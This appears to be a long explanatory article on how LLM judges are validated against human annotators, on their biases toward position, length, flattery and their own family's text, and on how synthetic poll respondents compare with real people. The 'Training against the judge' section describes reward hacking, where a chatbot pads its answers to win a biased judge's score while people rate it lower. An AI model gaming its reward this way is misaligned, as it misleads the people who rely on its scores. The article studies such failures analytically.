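Judging is much easier with a reference answer. Han and colleagues cite JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark of hard answer pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, on which many strong judges did only slightly better than chance. In their own study, they used only experts based in North America with native-level English, and they list medicine, law and other languages as areas for future work. A kappa of 0.8 on English questions with reference answers is therefore not evidence of how well the same judge would grade legal advice in Polish.

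### Agreement in expert and everyday tasks

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets that several people had labelled. Five of the datasets had fixed categories. The last column shows the model that did best on each dataset.

| Task | Annotators | People with each other | Best model with the majority of people |
|---|---|---|---|
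| How two words are related (16 options) | Crowdworkers | 33% | 39% |
| Which chatbot conversation is better (MT-Bench) | Experts | 66% | 68% |
| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 69% | 63% |
| How climate articles frame their subject | Skilled annotators | 79% | 80% |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | Crowdworkers | 86% | 91% |

The last column has the built-in advantage described above, so a lead of one or two points over the human column isn't evidence that the model is as good as a person. On emotional support, the best model falls short of the human column even with this advantage.

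For other tasks, which used ratings on a scale, the researchers calculated correlations. Six skilled annotators scored photographs of skin lesions for signs of melanoma, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other. Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings. When three experts rated summaries, their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with each other, but the best model's correlation with the experts was only 0.54.

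A researcher reading a table like this still has to decide whether 63% is close enough to 69%, and whether the gap could be due to chance. Calderon and colleagues designed their test to give a yes or no answer on whether a judge is good enough.

### The alternative annotator test

The test compares the model with one person at a time, and uses the other people as the standard for both.

1. At least three people label a random sample of items, and the model labels the same items. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items.
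2. The researcher holds out one person. For each item, she calculates the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the held-out person. If the labels are ratings, she measures how far each is from the remaining people's ratings.
3. The model gets a point for the item if it matches the remaining people at least as well as the held-out person does. The held-out person gets a point if he matches them at least as well as the model does. If they tie, both get a point.
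4. She tests whether the model's share of points is greater than the held-out person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows the model to be slightly worse because it's cheaper.
5. She repeats this with each person held out, and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe check whether summaries are accurate, and the researcher holds out Chloe to compare her with the model. On one summary, Ana, Ben and the model say yes and Chloe says no. Only the model gets a point, because it agrees with Ana and Ben. On another, all four say yes, so both the model and Chloe get a point. Now suppose that over 50 summaries, both get a point on 43, only the model does on 4, and only Chloe does on 3. The model has points on 47 summaries (94%) and Chloe on 46 (92%).

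To find out if this could be luck, the researcher gives each summary a value d. It is 1 if only Chloe got the point, −1 if only the model did and 0 if both did. The test statistic is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n)

where d̄ is the average of these values, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of summaries. Here d̄ is −0.02 and s is about 0.38. With a margin of 0.15, t is about −3.2, and the probability of getting a result this favourable to the model if it were really worse than Chloe by the full margin is about 0.1%. The model wins against Chloe. With no margin, t is only about −0.4 and the probability is about 35%, so the model would not win, even though it scored slightly higher than she did.

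The margin therefore strongly affects the result in small samples. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, because experts cost more to hire. This sets the lowest bar in expert fields, where mistakes may matter most. For high-stakes work, they suggest requiring the model to win against more than half of the people, but leave that decision to the researcher.

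The correction in step 5 is necessary because each additional test gives the model another chance to win by luck. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three people, the model wins against all of them only if all three probabilities are below about 2.7%. Otherwise, it wins against two of them if the two lowest probabilities are below about 1.8%.

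*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used the test on two model judges that graded descriptions of what individual units inside a language model respond to. In the first task, the judge saw text that had activated a unit and chose which of five descriptions explained it best. In the second, the judge compared two descriptions of the same unit. Three graduate students labelled 50 items for each task, and the test's margin was 0.15.

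| Task | Judge | Judge's average share of points | Students' average share | People the judge won against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of five descriptions | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89% | 81% | 2 of 3 |
| Compare two descriptions | Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 88.5% | 3 of 3 |

Both judges passed. The judge with the bigger average lead beat fewer students, which can happen because a large lead over one student raises the average without helping against the others.

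In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the six models passed on eight of the ten datasets using a simple prompt. The results often varied within a dataset. All four models that could read images passed on the colours of skin lesions, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. On emotional support, all six models passed on how sensitive a reply was, and all six failed on four of the other nine qualities. None of the models passed on summaries with a simple prompt. When the prompt included four examples with human ratings, two of them usually won against at least half of the experts on samples of 100 summaries.

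The exception was MT-Bench, the source of the 2023 claim, on which none of the six models passed with any of the prompting methods. This doesn't show that Zheng and colleagues were wrong, because failing the test means only that there isn't enough evidence that the judge is as good as a person, not that the judge is worse. On average, only about two experts had labelled each pair of conversations, so after the researchers held one out, usually only one was left as the standard. The experts also disagreed on a third of the pairs. When people disagree this much, the results are noisy and even a good judge is unlikely to pass.

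### When annotators label different items

The test requires the same people to label the whole sample, which is often impractical. Crowdworkers may stop after a few items, and preference studies often collect only a few judgments from each of many people. A team that includes Calderon, Reichart and Dror developed a version without this requirement. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) could not have run the original test on 11 of the 20 datasets they used in *ALTRA-TEST*.

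The new test replaces one human label per item with the model's, instead of holding out a person. The researcher needs at least three human labels for each item but doesn't need to know who gave them. A computer draws items at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. For each drawn item, it picks three human labels and makes a copy in which the model's label replaces one of them. It then calculates the agreement within the all-human set and within the mixed set, and repeats the process 300 times.

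Omar and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can handle any number of raters and missing labels:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed agreement is higher than the human agreement minus a margin. The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − α). If people reach an alpha of 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so the mixed labels need an alpha above 0.56. If people reach 0.90, the margin is 0.01, so the mixed labels need an alpha above 0.89. This rule replaces the choice between a margin for experts and one for crowdworkers, and it is stricter on tasks where people agree more.

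The researchers set the margin using simulated annotators, whose accuracy they could control. With 200 items, a simulated model that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and one that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate model still passed 88% of the time. When they adjusted the two tests to pass worse models equally often, the new test passed more of the better ones. Results were similar on a dataset of photographs with known correct labels, where people labelled 94% of the photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

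Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, which asks for reasoning before the answer, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best, they passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is probably a little too high, because trying several methods on the same items gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method.

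The table shows some of the text tasks, on which 11 models were compared using the standard prompt. It gives alpha for people alone, then for the mixed labels with the best and worst models.

| Task | People only | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Sentiment of restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
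| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Moral judgments of real-life stories | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Preference between AI answers | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.06 |

Subjective tasks were not always the hardest for the models. On moral judgments, where people often disagree, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels increased agreement. On loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, but every model failed by a wide margin. All 11 models passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. You therefore can't tell whether a model can do a task from how much people agree on it or from how the model did on another task.

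When people agree barely more than chance, replacing one of them with anything makes little difference, so even a model that answers at random can pass the test. In the simulations, this began to happen once human alpha fell below 0.1. Several of the real datasets had alphas this low, including preferences between AI-generated videos (0.04) and between synthetic voices (0.01). Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

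### What a pass does and doesn't show

A pass shows that the model can do about as well as one person from this group on items like the ones in the sample, but not that it can replace the whole group. In the example of three people who are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, so replacing all three with a model that is as good as one of them would roughly double the number of wrong labels. Asking the same model three times may not help much, because it could repeat the same mistake each time.

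The result also applies only to the kinds of items that people labelled. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to grade how chatbots answer ordinary questions and questions with a false assumption, such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Three graduate students labelled about 75 questions of each kind, and the judge won against all three on both. The judge also graded answers to questions about cancer, but the researchers left these out of the test because the students didn't have the medical expertise to label them. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the judge can grade medical answers.

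This case also shows how the choice of people affects the result. On questions with a false assumption, two of the students matched the others at least as well as the judge on 83% of items, but the third did so on only 40%, which made that student easy to beat. On ordinary questions, the judge and one student had the same share of points, 89.2%, and the judge still won because of the test's margin. The paper reports that the judge "was able to outperform humans" in every case, but the test also counts a tie or a small loss as a win.

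A model can also pass the test with annotators as a whole and still fail within some demographic groups. Omar and colleagues used a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, for which they knew the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with the whole group, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups when each was tested separately. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. The test also can't detect mistakes that people and the model share, such as a preference for longer answers, because human labels are its only standard.

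A pass applies only to the model and prompt tested. Calderon and colleagues found that adding four examples to GPT-4o's prompt cut its average winning rate on emotional support from 0.55 to 0.03, even though examples helped most models. Newer models aren't always better judges. In Judge's Verdict, GPT-4.1 passed with a kappa of 0.792, while the chat version of GPT-5, a later model, failed with 0.720. A company that switches to a new version of a model should therefore run the test again. If it still judges the same kind of items, it can reuse the human labels and pay only for the new model's answers.

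## Where do model judges depart from human judges?

A model judge can agree with people on 85% of pairs and still pick the wrong system. Suppose a company compares two chatbots on 1,000 questions, one that writes short answers and one that writes long ones, and people prefer the short answer on 550. The company tries two model judges, and each disagrees with people on 150 questions. The first judge is wrong 15% of the time whichever answer people preferred, so it picks the short answer on 535 questions and ranks the same chatbot first as people do. The second judge favours length, and in all 150 of its errors it picks the long answer where people preferred the short one. It therefore picks the short answer on only 400 questions and ranks the wrong chatbot first.

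| | Short-answer chatbot wins | Long-answer chatbot wins | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 550 | 450 | | |
| Judge with random errors | 535 | 465 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Judge that favours length | 400 | 600 | 85% | 0.71 |

Random errors shrink the short-answer chatbot's lead but don't reverse it. The other judge favours detail and reverses the ranking, which can't be detected from the agreement rate or kappa. Asking more questions wouldn't remove this bias, or the similar one in Tencent's labeller.

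To find biases like this, researchers change something that shouldn't affect the verdict and check whether the verdict changes.

### Order of presentation

The simplest test shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. Each answer comes first once, so an unbiased judge picks the first-placed answer exactly half the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test on 21 models from nine providers, using the conversations from MT-Bench, and measured how far each model was from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4, GPT-5.4 by 8.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5 and Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, by 19.2. Small, cheap models generally did worst. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would be off by less than 5 points, but only one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was.

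Asking the judge the same question again doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, meaning they almost always repeated their verdicts.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. When *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them. GPT-4o-mini did the same on 273 of its 329 order-dependent pairs. Yet in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test, GPT-4o-mini mostly chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points. A company therefore has to measure the bias on its own task.

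A model judge with a small overall bias towards one position can also change many verdicts when the answers are swapped, because leaning towards the first answer on some pairs offsets leaning towards the second on others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when the order of the answers was reversed in 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of them and Llama 3 8B on 76.2%.

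The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and keep only the verdicts that match. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends recording the contradictory ones as ties. Either method removes the advantage of position, but it doubles the number of judgments and doesn't show which answer is better when the verdicts conflict. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the correct label on 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where their verdict was the same in both orders, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. A result near 50% is unsurprising for the second group, because exactly one of two contradictory verdicts is right. The researchers could also predict many of these changes from the judge's internal activity during a single reading, which might make some of the second readings unnecessary.

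Position matters most when the two systems are close. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two judges compare a stronger model with a clearly weaker one ten times in each order, and the same model won every time. The researchers warn that they didn't test near-ties at scale.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Length is harder to isolate than order, because a longer answer usually differs in other ways too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. For example, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to make it longer, then shortened the long version. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

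They did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In their example about the benefits of exercise, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the flattering version tells the user that they are absolutely right to ask.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers tested four open reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data, and three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

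The reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

The models largely agreed with people on formatting. They chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists about as much. The reward models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of these pairs. A strong preference for a style therefore doesn't always depart from human judgment.

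The prompted judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models didn't choose it more often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. As with the doubles in the data-centre example, totals can be similar even when individual choices differ.

The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature was correlated with winning. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, which means that answers with more of a feature tended to win with the reward model but were slightly less likely to win with people.

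This may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people had picked the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. Technical terms often accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. When the researchers separated jargon from the rest of the answer, people mostly disliked the jargon.

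The human judgments have weaknesses too. On the length pairs, the published agreement figures imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six, so some of the disagreement with the majority is probably noise. The researchers did the vagueness labelling themselves because the questions were technical, and they knew the study's aim.

Norman and colleagues got a much more reassuring result on length. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Newer models can't fully explain why the two studies differ, since both included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test is a more likely reason. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers, some longer because they say more and others because they ramble, so a judge can show no overall preference for length and still choose a padded answer over one that is otherwise equal. Norman and colleagues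 also used only one set of judging instructions.

### Text from the same model family

A judge that often picks its own model's answers may be right, because that model may write the best answers. One way to test this is to compare the judge's ranking of an answer with other judges' rankings of the same answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how model judges ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, so a count of wins would have missed the bias. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges evidently favour text like their own even without a label.

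One explanation for why model judges favor their own outputs is familiarity. A language model gives a high probability to text that resembles what it would write, and it may score such text more generously. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared a judge's own outputs with other outputs that were about equally familiar to it. On its measure, where 1 means no self-preference, the most familiar group scored 1.48 for coding tasks and 1.03 for health questions. Familiarity therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, at least for code.

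Not all model judges favor outputs from their own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three large judges on outputs from smaller models of the same families. Relative to the other judges, Gemma raised its own family's win rate by 3.8% and Llama by 2.6%, while Qwen lowered its family's by 2.8%.

All these tests use other models as the standard, and models may share tastes that people lack. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) used people instead. Students in an introductory programming course wrote 90 descriptions of what short pieces of code do. Nine teaching assistants each wrote feedback on 30 of them, and OpenAI's o1 wrote feedback on all 90. Three researchers, who didn't know who had written the feedback, scored every piece from 0 to 2 on five criteria, such as whether it identified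 a mistake and whether it avoided giving away the answer. Then o1 scored the same feedback with the same criteria.

Human raters gave o1's feedback an average of 8.50 out of 10, and only two of the nine assistants scored higher. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than people did, and the assistants' feedback lower. A comparison that used only o1's scores would have correctly ranked o1 above the assistants on average, but exaggerated the gap. If the assistants had been slightly better than o1, the same bias could have reversed the result.

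Model and human judges differ in more than self-preference. When the researchers ranked assistants by how often their feedback beat o1's, people put the fourth assistant ahead of the sixth and o1 did the opposite, although both assistants had written their own feedback. On a typical criterion, two people gave the same score about 80% of the time, and o1 matched a person about 70% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because the three researchers had discussed 60 examples before scoring the rest, whereas o1 had only the written criteria.

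### When the standard is what readers respond to

Raters in a study read carefully because they are paid to. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared models with ordinary readers, using 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu (a Chinese question-and-answer site), Quora and Reddit. Answers to popular questions get more votes, so the researchers ranked each answer only against others to the same question and sorted the answers into four levels.

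Four models ranked real answers that readers had voted on. The average rank correlation between the models' rankings and the readers' votes was 0.182 for Claude, −0.004 for Llama, −0.080 for DeepSeek and −0.127 for GPT, where random ranking would give 0. The models identified the most popular answer 8% to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

To see why, the researchers asked the same four families to write answers aimed at each level of popularity. For higher levels, the models added more claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among the real answers, popularity was linked more to emotion and memorable phrasing, and answers with more explicit reasoning were slightly less popular. A formula that the researchers fitted to the models' answers predicted the intended popularity of other model-written answers almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.947) but did not predict the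 popularity of real ones (−0.073).

However, votes depend on more than preference, including when an answer appeared, who wrote it and how the site displayed it. When 100 people compared AI answers with real ones side by side, they said they would rather endorse the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs, even though they thought the real answer looked more human in 93.3%. A model judge that ranks the AI answer first would agree with this panel but mispredict the votes, so the company has to decide whether it wants to predict votes or preferences.

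### Training against the judge

A bias that rarely matters when a model judge evaluates existing answers can matter much more when a company trains a chatbot to score well with that judge. Suppose 100 words of padding lower people's rating of an answer by 0.1 points out of 10 but raise the judge's score by 0.2. Existing answers vary by several points in quality and by perhaps 100 words in padding, so the judge ranks them nearly as people do. But training can add padding to every answer, and 1,000 extra words would raise the judge's score by 2 points while lowering people's rating by 1.

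This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing better at what the score is supposed to measure. Bharadwaj and colleagues warn that reward models which overvalue length or vagueness encourage it, although they didn't train a chatbot with their own reward models. Tencent's chatbot, which produced inaccurate commentary, is a likely example in practice. The penalty for moving away from the original chatbot limits the damage, but doesn't change which answers the reward model scores higher.

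Agreement rates measured before a model is trained on the judge's scores are therefore a poor guide to agreement afterwards, because the earlier answers were not optimized for those scores. A milder version of the problem can occur without training. If a team tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the highest judge score, it selects partly for quality and partly for whatever the judge overrates.

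### Why more judges don't help much

A panel of different models can offset one judge's odd tastes only if the models make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label served as the correct answer.

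Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated and turned this into a number of effectively independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges count as nine votes if φ is 0, but as one if φ is 1, because they all make the same mistakes. The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. With the same φ, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The human annotators also shared errors, but Kohli's figure for them on the same task was 5.8 votes.

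The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority should have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentence pairs, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong about 9% of the time, while nine independent judges of this quality would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent judges.

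A panel still has some use, because its 72.0% is better than the average member's 67.5% and a company doesn't usually know in advance which judge will be best. But extra judges can't remove a bias that all of them share, such as favouring longer answers.

Using more varied judges may not solve this either. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open models judged 1,133 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, and they counted as about 3.5 independent judges. Differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove the shared errors. If ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, a statistical test that treats the 1,000 votes as separate observations will make the result look far more certain than it is. The paper compares this with a safer test that counts each pair once.

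### What rubrics and retraining leave behind

Asking the judge to compare answers in both orders deals with position bias fairly well. Length bias is harder to control. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting answers to a fixed length before judging, but it doesn't test either method. Cutting also removes useful material from answers that need to be long.

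A rubric with separate criteria leaves less room for vague impressions, but it didn't prevent self-preference in the teaching study, where o1 had the full rubric with a description of each score. o1 marked the assistants down on guidance and on acknowledging what the student got right, and marked itself up on three criteria, so the bias entered through the individual scores.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried retraining reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward model to still prefer the other answer. The table shows the change in percentage points after 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature.

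| Feature | How often the reward models chose the answer with more of it | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Only the drops in disagreement for vagueness and jargon are large enough to rule out chance. The retraining overcorrected for lists and flattery, where the reward models hadn't been choosing the altered answer more often than people did. On average, the retrained models still contradicted the human majority on 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%.

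The retrained reward models scored about the same on RewardBench as before, so a company choosing its reward model by that benchmark would have noticed neither the bias nor the repair. Chen and colleagues recommend having experts score a representative part of the data to find the size and direction of a judge's bias. The sample has to include text from every system in the comparison. In their study, a sample of only the assistants' feedback would have shown that o1 was too strict, but not that it was too generous to itself.

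## How close do polls of synthetic respondents come to polls of people?

In an April 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 34% of American adults approved of Donald Trump's performance as president. Pew also put the question to AI doubles of the people it had surveyed, and 46% of the doubles approved. In June, the US survey company Verasight reported that its synthetic poll had come within about 2 points of real surveys on the same question. The two organisations built their simulated respondents and measured the error in different ways, and both choices affect how close a synthetic poll appears to be.

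### From a persona to a pipeline

Argyle and colleagues ran an influential early test in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They wrote descriptions of thousands of people who had answered the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 predict each person's vote for president. The predictions matched people's real choices about 90% of the time, as summarized in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). Votes are easy to predict because people's party and ideology largely reveal their choice.

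*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) compared ChatGPT's answers with the same survey. The averages were close to the real ones, but the simulated answers varied less, and regression coefficients often differed significantly from the real ones. A regression coefficient estimates how much people's answers change with one trait, such as age, when their other traits stay the same. A political scientist using the simulation could therefore get the average right but be wrong about who holds which view. Small changes to the prompt's wording also changed the answers, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months.

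The simplest synthetic poll uses a short persona prompt. In *Your Polls on ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) describes how Verasight wrote one for each of 1,500 people who had taken a real survey. One persona is a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000 to $75,000 and moderate, independent politics. The prompt also gives a question and the possible answers, and tells the model to return the most likely one. The researchers weight and count the 1,500 answers as they would in an ordinary poll.

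On presidential approval, the best of several OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini, was off by about 4 points on average. A poll question asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among real people, 28% wanted to limit the rules, 43% wanted to keep them and 29% didn't know. Among simulated respondents, the shares were 59%, 41% and 0%.

The instruction to return the most likely answer helps explain the missing "don't know" answers. Suppose half of the people with a certain profile want to keep the rules and a third don't know. "Keep the rules" is the most likely answer for each of them, so no simulated person with that profile answers "don't know".

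When Verasight next added 50 real people's profiles and answers to the prompt, the average error rose from 4 points to 6. A follow-up, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns), added voting records and each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs, and switched to GPT-5. Predictions of people's votes in the midterm elections improved, but predictions of presidential approval got worse.

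Verasight then built a longer pipeline, which it calls THESEUS. It doesn't copy the people in a survey but assembles a new population. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, describe it in five steps:

1. A computer draws 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records. Each simulated person gets a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location.
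2. The researchers add facts about the local area, such as its median income and its vote in 2020.
3. Census records don't include political views, so statistical models predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. Filling in missing facts like this is called imputation. The researchers trained these models on about 15,000 interviews from ten Verasight surveys.
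4. GPT-5.4 reads each profile, reasons about it step by step and gives a probability for every possible answer to 16 questions.
5. In an optional step, the model also estimates the national result directly, and the software moves everyone's probabilities by a uniform amount until the total is halfway to that estimate.

The researchers then weight the simulated people so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

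Step 4 deals with the problem in the zoning example. If a simulated person has a 65% chance of approving of Trump, a 30% chance of disapproving and a 5% chance of not knowing, the smaller shares still count towards the result. The prompt also tells the model that people usually answer "don't know" 2% to 5% of the time on presidential approval and 18% to 35% of the time on obscure policy questions, so some of the pipeline's realism comes from what the researchers already know about surveys.

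Pew's doubles are copies of real panel members, so Pew didn't have to impute any political views. Each double gave one answer to each question instead of a set of probabilities.

### Pew's three surveys

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares synthetic doubles with people on nearly 300 questions from surveys in January, March and April 2026. Most were political, but others covered subjects such as sleep and travel. For the last two surveys, Pew started the simulation the day after the real survey ended, so opinion had little time to change.

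Pew reports the average absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between the simulated and real percentages, ignoring its direction. Here is how it works for a question about when abortion should be legal:

| | Always legal | Usually legal | Usually illegal | Always illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23% | 37% | 28% | 11% |
| Doubles | 13% | 49% | 37% | 0% |
| Gap, in points | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

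The average gap between the simulated respondents and the people is 10.5 points. But the two "legal" answers add up to 62% for the simulated respondents and 60% for the people, so the simulation would look accurate in a newspaper that reported only that total. The simulation missed the people at both ends of the range, including the 11% who want abortion to be illegal in all cases. No simulated respondent gave that answer.

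The average error across all questions was 12 points, and the error exceeded 15 points on about 28% of them. The average was higher within most groups, at 16.1 points for Republicans, 13.6 for Democrats, 15.1 for Black adults and 12.5 for white adults. (Both party groups include people who lean towards the party.) A second human survey of the size Pew uses would usually be within a point or two of the first.

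Pew had asked more than 120 of the questions before, so a model's training data could have included the earlier results, but the average error on these questions was also 12 points.

Questions about recent events produced some of the largest errors. Only 3% of the doubles said they had heard a lot about data centres, compared with 25% of people, and 94% of the doubles said "a little". Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the doubles also overestimated support for the US strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Among Democrats, 9% of both doubles and people approved of the strikes, but among Republicans, 93% of doubles did, compared with 67% of people.

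The doubles also expressed uncertainty less often than people did. When an opinion question offered "not sure" as an answer, people chose it 16% of the time and doubles 4% of the time, even though the prompt explained that it was realistic not to know about some topics. Pew Research Center reports that on 13 factual questions, people were right about half the time and doubles about 80% of the time. For example, 52% of people knew that the First Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 98% of doubles. Doubles that didn't give the right answer nearly always chose "not sure", so the simulated public showed almost no mistaken beliefs.

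Pew Research Center found that 47% of the questions had at least one option that none of the doubles chose, which never happened with the real respondents. On other questions, nearly all the doubles agreed. For instance, 98% of the doubles but 42% of people thought that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries. Among Hispanic doubles, 97% were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43% of Hispanic adults.

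### Two models, two different publics

A polling company can't know in advance which model will be most accurate. Pew reran the January survey with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in place of Claude Opus 4.6, keeping the people and questions the same. The average errors were similar, at 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Claude, but Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) shows that the two models gave very different accounts of the country.

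| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the US | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Think most big issues have clear solutions | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Think abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Approve very strongly of Trump (among his 2024 voters) | 65% | 46% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 tended to choose answers at the ends of a scale, while Claude tended to choose the middle. Republicans were fervent supporters of Trump in the GPT-5.1 poll, but many were lukewarm in the Claude poll. The two polls even disagreed on whether Republicans liked the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Among real Republicans, 74% viewed him favourably, compared with 85% in the Claude poll. In the GPT-5.1 poll, 63% viewed him unfavourably.

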